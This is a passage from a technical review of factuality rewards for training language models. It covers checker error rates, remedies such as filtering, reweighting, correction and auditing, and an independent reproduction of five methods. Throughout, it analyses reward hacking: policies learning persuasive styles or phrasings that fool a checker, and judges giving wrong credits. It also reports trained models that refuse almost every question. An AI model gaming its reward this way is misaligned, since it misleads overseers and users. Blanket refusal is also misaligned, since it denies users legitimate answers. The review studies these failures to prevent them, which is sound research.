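Suppose the reward is 1 with probability t for a consistent answer and with probability f for an inconsistent one, and 0 otherwise. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant f cancels and the signal is scaled by t − f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, raising the share of consistent answers from 50% to 60% raises the average reward by 0.07, compared with 0.10 for an error-free reward. The policy learns more slowly but still in the right direction. If t equals f, the reward doesn't distinguish consistent from inconsistent answers, and if f is larger than t, training favors inconsistent answers.

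All of this assumes that every inconsistent answer has the same chance of passing. Now suppose that the policy can write in two styles and that the checker is easier to fool in one of them:

| | Plain style | Persuasive style |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are consistent | 70% | 50% |
| Consistent answers that pass (t) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Inconsistent answers that pass (f) | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Average reward | 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.05 = 0.645 | 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.650 |

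The persuasive style receives slightly more reward, so training moves the policy toward it even though its answers are less accurate. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because on an equal mix of the two styles the checker would have an overall f of about 0.27 and a t − f of 0.63, which is better than the leading systems' average on LLM-AggreFact.

An evaluator can also be less accurate during training than it was when tested beforehand. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that strong optimization moves a policy toward outputs that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable.

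Some systematic errors do no direct harm. If a search finds no evidence for any claim about a person, all the answers in a group may fail, and the policy then learns nothing from that prompt. It is worse if the search finds evidence only for the person's best-known achievements, because the reward then favors answers that mention only those.

### Errors over many claims

When a reward requires every claim to pass, a small error rate per claim becomes a large error rate per answer. If a checker wrongly fails 3% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a completely correct 30-claim answer passes only 0.97³⁰ ≈ 40% of the time. The reward therefore favors short answers even if the policy never makes a mistake. Three percent is optimistic, since the single model in the table above wrongly failed 11% of supported claims. At that rate, the same answer would pass only about 3% of the time.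 Errors within one answer are probably correlated in practice, which would make the real pass rate higher.

The test also becomes worse at separating good answers from bad ones. Suppose the checker passes a third of false claims. An answer with 29 true claims and one false one then passes 0.97²⁹ · 0.33 ≈ 14% of the time, compared with 40% for an answer with 30 true claims. The difference in pass rates is 0.40 − 0.14 = 0.26, whereas for a single claim it is t − f = 0.97 − 0.33 = 0.64.

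Factual precision does not penalize longer answers, since a correct answer scores 0.97 on average whether it has one claim or thirty. Judging the whole answer at once, as Binary RAR does, also keeps errors from compounding across claims, but the checker then has to find a single mistake in a long text.

### What checker errors do in training

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. They conclude that the outcome depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. These are some of the experiments they cite:

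| Error in the reward | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | Mathematics | 72.0% correct, compared with 75.9% without errors |
| Wrong answers pass with the word "python" | Arithmetic | 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% |
| Wrong answers pass if they open with "Certainly" | Arithmetic | 64.3% correct, compared with 85.6% |
| Program tests too lenient, but not in a way the policy could exploit | Code | Higher training reward, almost no change in accuracy on new problems |

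In these experiments, even very frequent errors did little damage when the policy couldn't exploit them. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though t − f was still 0.4. Random errors can lower the final accuracy when training uses a fixed budget and a KL penalty. Wrong passes did more harm than wrong failures. In a coding experiment with t − f held at 0.3, accuracy fell from 20.8% without errors to 16.0% when most errors were wrong failures and 14.6% when most were wrong passes.

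Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The formula for the shrinking signal applies to any pass-or-fail reward, but the amount of error a policy can tolerate may not carry over to facts. Programs that check mathematics answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones in an unusual format, whereas language-model judges more often accept wrong ones. In one surveyed study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Factual checkers score around 80%, yet RLEF doubled the share of fully supported summaries, so the threshold doesn't apply everywhere.

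Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence closer to factual text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended medical and science questions, and a language-model judge decided which items on a checklist each answer met. Every 25 training steps, they checked the items the judge had newly credited and counted a credit as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it.

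With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The policy was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge without meeting the criteria. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine were wrong, with no upward trend.

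The gap between the two judges had looked much smaller before training. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger models on 83% of items, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them on 92%. During training, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited things the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim.

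Using a more accurate judge does not fix a reward that targets the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi found that, on 78.4% of prompts, judges who did not use the checklist preferred the original model to the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct and less relevant. Claim-based rewards can similarly encourage true but irrelevant statements.

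### Keeping pairs on which checkers agree

One remedy is to discard doubtful labels before training. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* scores two summaries of the same document with SummaC and with SBERTScore, which compares sentence vectors. It keeps the pair for DPO only if both metrics rank the same summary higher. Because the method uses only these rankings, it needs no weights to combine the two scores, which are on different scales.

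Suppose each checker picks the wrong summary in 20% of pairs, independently of the other. Both are right on 64% of pairs, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on 32%. Dropping the disagreements leaves 68% of the pairs, of which 0.04/0.68 ≈ 6% have the wrong label. If the checkers instead share half of their errors, both are right on 70% of pairs and both are wrong on 10%. Dropping the disagreements now removes only 20% of the pairs, and 12.5% of the rest have the wrong label.

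The filter removed 27% to 37% of pairs. It raised BART's AlignScore on XSum with very similar pairs from 78.5 to 86.6. Overall, filtering improved results in 11 of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and pairing method. It slightly worsened the other five, which all used the two older models, BART and GPT-J.

The gains over the starting model were also much smaller for newer models. A Llama 3.2 model's XSum score rose from 86.1 to 88.7, and a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model's rose from 82.5 to 83.2. In seven of eight comparisons of overall quality, GPT-4o-mini chose the starting model's summaries more often, apparently because they contained more detail.

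Agreement between checkers helps only when they make different mistakes. In *HALLMARK (2026)*, a benchmark for detecting invented citations, a majority vote of three language models was right on 97.5% of 80 real fabrications. It was right on only 32.7% of 52 genuine papers that an earlier labeling had wrongly marked as fabricated, because the models tended to make the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. So combining different kinds of checker, such as an entailment classifier and a search-based one, is likely to help more than adding another similar judge.

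Requiring confidence as well as agreement makes the remaining labels more reliable. In GauntletScore, two models were both highly confident in 20% of cases that the claim was supported, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. About 78% of all claims in the test were supported, which makes such verdicts easier to get right. This filter also supplies only positive examples, so a developer would need another source of reliable negative examples.

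### Weighting each verdict by its evidence

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, keep all the verdicts but reduce the influence of doubtful ones. Their method trains reasoning models on questions that come with Wikipedia passages. It assumes that a verdict is more trustworthy if it changes when the most relevant evidence disappears:

1. GPT-4o splits the chain of thought into claims and records which tokens each one came from.
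2. A small checker gives each claim a support score h from 0 to 1, which the method rescales to r = 2h − 1.
3. The method removes the passage sentence most similar to the claim and runs the checker again. The change in r is Δ.
4. The claim's weight is w = σ((Δ − 0.16)/0.2), where 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data.
5. If the whole response has an advantage of A, the claim's tokens get (1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|.

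A large weight lets the verdict on the claim override the advantage of the response. A small one leaves the tokens closer to the advantage they would have had anyway. (The weighted scores also count toward the reward for the whole response.) The following table gives three made-up cases:

| Claim | A | h before and after | Δ | w | Token advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, verdict depends on the evidence | −1 | 0.90, 0.20 | 1.4 | 1.00 | +0.80 |
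| Supported, verdict hardly depends on it | −1 | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.43 | −0.23 |
| Invented, not mentioned in the evidence | +1 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0.31 | +0.41 |

In the first case, training reinforces a well-supported claim even though it appears in a poor response. In the third case, the passages never mention the invented detail, so removing a sentence can't change the verdict. The method therefore gives the correct rejection little weight and still reinforces the invention. It can also undervalue a true claim that two sentences each support, because removing one leaves the other.

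The underlying assumption has some experimental support. In a pilot with 100 questions, Xie and colleagues compared three checkers with human labels, and each was more accurate on claims with a larger Δ. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and tested it on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval. These are the average scores:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| GRPO with rewards for format and answer only | 23.2 |
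| FaithRL with filtered updates | 23.6 |
| FARCA without reliability weights | 24.4 |
| FARCA with one advantage per sentence | 24.4 |
| FARCA | 25.4 |

Reliability weights added about one point, as did assigning credit to individual claims instead of whole sentences. FARCA also beat FaithRL by 2.2 points with a Llama model of the same size. It scored 63.2% on the mathematics test MATH-500, compared with 53.2% for GRPO on the same training data. The mathematics problems had no factual evidence to weigh, so this gain may come from some other difference between the runs, which could also have affected the factual scores.

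### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows t and f, a simple formula removes the error on average. A reward r of 0 or 1 becomes

(r − f)/(t − f).

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a pass gets a reward of 1.14 and a failure gets −0.29. A consistent answer then averages 0.9 · 1.14 − 0.1 · 0.29 ≈ 1, and an inconsistent one averages 0. In GRPO, this correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/(t − f), so it cancels out if the method then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Developers therefore have to apply the correction after that division. Because the correction scales every advantage, it also enlarges the effect of each wrong verdict, by a factor of ten if t − f is only 0.1.

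The correction is most useful when error rates differ between kinds of answer. In the example of the two styles, using each style's own value of f gives the correct ranking:

- Plain: (0.645 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 0.70
- Persuasive: (0.650 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.50

With the overall f of 0.27, the corrected rewards are about 0.596 and 0.604, and the less accurate style still gets the higher reward. The developer therefore needs to know in advance which styles mislead the checker.

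A variant called forward correction needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers. In a mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the trainers estimated this rate by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second model. When the checker's rejections depended on the answer's format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With a real checker's errors, it raised the score by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

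Forward correction failed when the reference answers contained the same mistakes the model tended to make, even when it used the true error rates. A similar problem could arise with facts if the retrieved pages repeat a misconception the model has also learned. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that a policy had learned to exploit.

### Auditing and retraining the checker

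Error rates measured before training can become wrong as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study outside reinforcement learning, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. They recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

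For a factuality reward, this means having people, or a stronger checker with better evidence, label a sample of new answers. The sample must contain enough inconsistent answers. If the reward's checker passes 20 out of 100 inconsistent answers, the estimate of f is 0.20, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Sampling only high-reward answers would show which inconsistent answers the policy is being rewarded for, but it would not give an estimate of f.

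Mahmoud and colleagues' method for measuring wrong credits can serve as an ongoing audit because it covers only what the judge has begun to reward since the last check. They also propose a signal that needs no other judge. The policy writes answers with the checklist in its prompt, and the signal is how much less probable those answers would be without the checklist. This gap narrowed while the policy was really improving. With the weak judge, it stopped narrowing or widened again midway through training, although the reward kept rising. In all four runs, the signal indicated a stopping point within 100 steps of the one indicated by the stronger models' scores. It requires a checklist for each question, so a reward based only on a search for contradictions would need a different signal.

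An audit method also needs testing, ideally on a judge with known faults. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* introduces a testbed that adds chosen biases to a judge and tracks how a policy learns to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment of this type in which policies exploited six of eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent that had no information about the judge's biases flagged all six runs. An audit only at the end of training would have missed most of the period when these policies were learning to exploit the biases.

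Once an audit finds such an error, the developer can retrain the checker on it. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics experiment in which some policies learned to produce short or empty outputs that a judge accepted as correct. Fine-tuning the judge on these outputs reduced the average number of wrong passes per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found outputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

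Hallucination Self-Play repeats this cycle of attack and retraining before using the detector as a reward. An equivalent cycle during reinforcement learning would be to label some of the policy's latest high-scoring answers, add the checker's mistakes to its training data, retrain it and rescore the answers before continuing. The retraining data should also include correct answers in the same style. Otherwise the checker may learn to reject the style itself, and the policy would lose reward for true statements.

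## Testing whether training made a model more factual

Most results for these methods come from the people who designed them, and each group chose its own model, questions and checker. In October 2026 Amatya and colleagues published an independent reproduction of five methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, Meta's reward for precision and relevance, and FAITH. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, then applied all five to the same model and ran the same tests on each resulting model. They could not fully reproduce the published results for any of the five methods, and on the common tests almost no result was better than the untrained model's.

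### How FAITH works

In FAITH, the prompt tells the model whether it is likely to know the answer. To find out, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, sample six answers to each training question. They count the question as known if at least one answer is right, and the model as "honest" about it if all six answers mean the same thing. The prompt then states the result in words. The reward for an answer is

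R = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + b,

where b is +2 for known and honest, +1 for known but not honest, −1 for unknown but honest, and −2 for neither. A separate model finally corrects the answer with the help of Wikipedia passages.

The bonus b depends only on the question, so all answers to one question get the same bonus and their rewards differ only by correctness. Dong and colleagues want the model to decline questions it can't answer, but this reward doesn't encourage that, because a refusal earns no more than a wrong answer.

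### Each method in its original setting

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Gain in biography FActScore over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | AlpacaEval win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | Right answers among SimpleQA questions attempted | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
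| Meta's method | Biography precision | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| Meta's method | AlpacaFact precision | 60.2% to 79.7% | 61.9% to 64.7% |
| FAITH, without the correcting model | Gain from reinforcement learning on known questions | +1.2 | +0.3 |

When Amatya and colleagues retested FLAME, it made biographies more accurate but also made the model less helpful, which Lin and colleagues had not found. Because Lin and colleagues had released neither code nor reward models, Amatya and colleagues had to build substitutes and use a newer judge. These changes may explain part of the drop in the win rate.

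The FactAlign result understates how well the method works, because the retraining left out the general-purpose preference data, and Huang and Chen had found no gain without it. The model they released was a small but real improvement on its starting point, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100, with unsupported claims falling from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer and supported claims rising from 30.5 to 32.4.

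KnowRL's score on SimpleQA rose because the model declined far more questions, even though it got fewer right. The original scoring divides right answers by the number of questions attempted, which excludes refusals. On 500 questions, the starting model declined 51 and got 9 of the other 449 right, or 2.0%. The released KnowRL model declined 465 and got 2 of the other 35 right, or 5.7%. Wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, a much larger reduction than Ren and colleagues had reported on SimpleQA, but a model that declines 93% of questions is of little use.

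Training KnowRL from scratch was also sensitive to the training setup. The released code sets a learning rate ten times the one in the paper. Every run that used this rate, or that skipped the initial fine-tuning, produced a model that refused at least 97% of the time. One run with the paper's settings and the fine-tuning stage produced a model that refused only 0.2% of the time.

The run of Meta's method lasted 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and its average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Amatya and colleagues interpret this as a limit on what a tenth of the training can achieve, not as a judgment of the method.

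FAITH's reinforcement learning helped on two of four question sets. The model almost never refused, as one would expect from its reward, even though its own estimator labeled 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five research groups about the differences between papers and code. Only the FAITH group had replied by the time the study appeared. The group supplied the missing data for the correcting model and confirmed that it had lost the settings for the Llama version.

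### All five on one model

For the common tests, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. They trained only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model, and kept the original weights fixed. GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 SimpleQA and 817 TruthfulQA questions. All figures below are percentages, and the "wrong" columns are 100 minus the right answers and abstentions.

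| Training | SimpleQA: right | Abstained | Wrong | TruthfulQA: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 81.2 | 15.4 | 41.6 | 10.8 | 47.6 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 11.7 | 42.4 | 10.8 | 46.8 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 15.5 | 43.5 | 11.1 | 45.4 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 14.6 | 40.3 | 12.4 | 47.3 |
| Meta's method | 5.2 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 36.8 | 40.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 17.0 | 2.9 | 80.1 |

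No method significantly raised accuracy on either set. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by about 18 points with Meta's method and about 25 with FAITH. The other three methods stayed within two points of the untrained model, a difference no larger than the margin of error.

Accuracy alone would be a misleading measure of Meta's method. On SimpleQA, the model trained with this method had the highest accuracy, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the untrained model. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy dropped sharply, but it also gave fewer wrong answers because it declined to answer many more questions.

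VeriScore graded the long answers twice, once with all claims and once after a language model removed those irrelevant to the prompt. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the untrained model. All figures except the claim counts are percentages.

| Training | Biographies: supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims | AlpacaFact: precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@19, relevant claims |
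|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 | 61.8 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 | 49.2 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 | 59.8 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1* | 23.7* | 29.1* | 58.2 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| Meta's method | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2* | 62.4 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2* | 3.6* | 10.1* | 9.7* | 1.2* |

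Only two of these scores rose significantly, both on biographies with irrelevant claims removed. FAITH's precision rose, but this means little because its biographies contained an average of 0.4 supported claims each. Meta's method gained 1.7 points in F1@20, but the gain is not significant with K set to 23, the median when the pool used to set K includes the method's own answers.

The remaining significant differences were declines. KnowRL's precision and recall fell on biographies. When all claims were counted, FLAME's recall fell on both sets, and FactAlign's recall and F1@19 fell on AlpacaFact. FAITH lost nearly all its recall.

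### What the rewards encouraged

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favored length, format or brevity over factual accuracy. Their clearest example is Meta's reward, which counts a supported claim whether or not it answers the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 for precision. An answer that stayed on topic with 14 of 20 claims supported would score 14/21, or 0.67, and the relevance bonus could add only 0.1.

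The reward allows this kind of padding, but the evidence that training caused it is weak. After training with Meta's method, 36% of the biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, the lowest share among the methods that gave full answers. The highest was 46%. Removing such claims lowered biography precision by 6.8 points for the untrained model and 4.1 points for the model trained with Meta's method. On AlpacaFact, the trained model's precision fell more, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7 for the untrained model. The policy's reward also barely rose in 400 steps, so it can't have learned to exploit the reward much.

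KnowRL and FAITH both rely on short questions with a known answer, and they fail in opposite ways on prompts that need long answers. KnowRL's factuality check looks up Wikipedia pages by title, but open-ended prompts don't supply a title, so that part of the reward provides no training signal. KnowRL's biographies contained more claims than the untrained model's but fewer supported ones. FAITH's average biography shrank from 274 words to 3.

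FAITH's answers had already shrunk to three words after supervised fine-tuning on short reference answers, before any reinforcement learning. Similarly, the accuracy of Meta's method on TruthfulQA was 23.6% after fine-tuning and 23.1% at the end of training. Across the methods, training after fine-tuning changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points and long-form precision and F1@K by less than 3 points, and none of these changes was significant. The largest losses therefore came from the fine-tuning examples rather than the rewards.

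### How far the negative results reach

Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on one 8-billion-parameter model, with small adapters and usually less training than in the original work. Full-scale training might change the model more. The common test was particularly unfair to FLAME, whose main idea is to fine-tune a model on its own answers, because they reused answers written by Llama-2 70B instead.

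The methods may still work, even though they produced no significant gain under these conditions. Tests of the released models are more informative because they don't depend on how well anyone reproduced the training. Those tests confirmed a small gain for FactAlign and showed that KnowRL's score came from refusals.

### How much the tests themselves change the scores

Amatya and colleagues also varied the tests while leaving the trained models alone.

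| Choice | Alternatives | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant claims | Keep or remove | Precision falls by 4 to 15 points for methods that answer at length |
| Evidence | Web search or the person's Wikipedia article | Biography precision falls by about 20 points |
| Recall setting | K = 5 or K = 29 | The untrained model's biography F1@K falls from 44.2 to 33.1 |
| Judge | GPT-4o or gpt-oss-120b | Up to a third of TruthfulQA verdicts change |
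| Answers without claims | Score as zero or leave out | FAITH's AlpacaFact precision rises from 10.1 to 78.1 |
| Test questions | Original LongFact or a version regenerated in 2026 | F1@100 shifts by about 19 points for the same model |

On long answers, the first three choices changed the scores more than training did, except for FAITH, whose scores collapsed after training. Such changes matter little to a comparison if they affect every model equally. Changing K mostly preserved the ranking of the methods, and the large TruthfulQA losses remained under the second judge.

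The choice of evidence matters more because it changed the ranking. Meta's method and FLAME had slightly lower biography precision than the untrained model with web search, but higher precision with Wikipedia, where the gain for Meta's method was significant. A researcher could therefore report either a loss or a gain from the same answers. The Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, so the two checks largely scored different facts.

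Checkers also vary from run to run. Two VeriScore runs on the same answers extracted identical claims less than half the time. In the FactAlign tests, scoring one model twice on 64 prompts gave results 1.5 points apart.

To check VeriScore itself, two of the researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If these rates held for all biography claims, the untrained model's precision would be about

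0.97 · 0.35 + 0.35 · 0.65 ≈ 57%

instead of 35%. This is only a rough estimate, since it ignores the claims on which the two people disagreed. The relevance filter had a similar weakness. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the true effect of irrelevant claims is probably smaller than 4 to 15 points.

Methods that alter how a model produces an answer without changing the model itself are hard to compare for a similar reason. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* found that studies of these methods use many different benchmarks and models.

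### A test procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for anyone who wants to know whether training worked:

1. Compare the untrained model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the final model. Otherwise a change caused by the fine-tuning examples can look like an effect of the reward.
2. Fix the questions, the evidence source and K before seeing any results, and score all the models in the same session.
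3. Use at least one checker that played no part in training, preferably of a different type or with different evidence.
4. Have people rate a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Include plenty of claims the checker rejected, since that is where VeriScore made most of its mistakes.
5. Report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as shares of all questions. Accuracy on attempted questions is useful only alongside these three numbers.
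6. For long answers, report length, the number of supported claims, coverage of the points a good answer needs, and precision with and without irrelevant claims.
7. Test abilities that the training did not target, such as following instructions, mathematics and writing.
8. Repeat the training several times with different random seeds.

The sample of answers rated by humans will usually be small, so it can confirm only large effects. If raters judge 200 answers from a model and find half fully supported, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

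Automatic tests can detect smaller differences if every model answers the same questions. For example, the reinforcement learning stage of Meta's method corrected 38 TruthfulQA answers and made 42 correct ones wrong. If these changes were due to chance, the two counts would typically differ by about √80 ≈ 9. They would have to differ by about 18 questions, or 2.2 percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant. They differ by only four, which could easily be due to chance.

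A test of this kind accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen. Training results also vary by chance, because the policy samples different answers in each run. If three runs of one method change factual precision by +4, +1 and −2 points, the average gain is one point with a standard error of about 1.7, which is not good evidence that the method works. Someone who trained only once could have published any of the three results, including the 4-point gain that would have looked like a success.

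### What developers disclose

Large developers report on hallucination when they release a model, but seldom in enough detail to apply this procedure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI plots the rates in a chart and warns that they are much higher than in ordinary use, because it deliberately chose difficult cases. Such a test may also make a new model look better than it is, because the cases come from older models' errors and may miss the errors typical of the new one.

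The card's training section describes reinforcement learning for reasoning but does not mention a factuality reward, so readers can't tell whether the improvement came from such a reward, from better knowledge or from something else.

Percentage reductions without a starting rate are even harder to interpret. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance. That could mean a fall from 20% of claims to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%.

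Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. A high score on a hallucination test doesn't always mean that a model hallucinates little. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 the highest score at the time on its test of knowledge and hallucination, but attributed the score to more correct answers rather than a low hallucination rate.

Some of OpenAI's 2025 figures are more useful because they separate right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues report that gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% of questions, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%, while the older o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini would rank slightly higher.

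For long answers, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the GPT-5 release, reports both the share of claims that were incorrect and the number of correct claims per response. The share of incorrect claims was 4.5% with gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% with o3, a drop of almost two thirds, but gpt-5-thinking also made slightly fewer correct claims per response (7.2 compared with 7.7).

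The GPT-6 Astra card also corrects for length on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians. Answers are graded against a list of desired points, so a model could otherwise raise its score by writing more. The correction deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.2 with an average of 3,185 characters, so its adjusted score is 68.2 − 1.47 · 1,185/500 ≈ 64.7.
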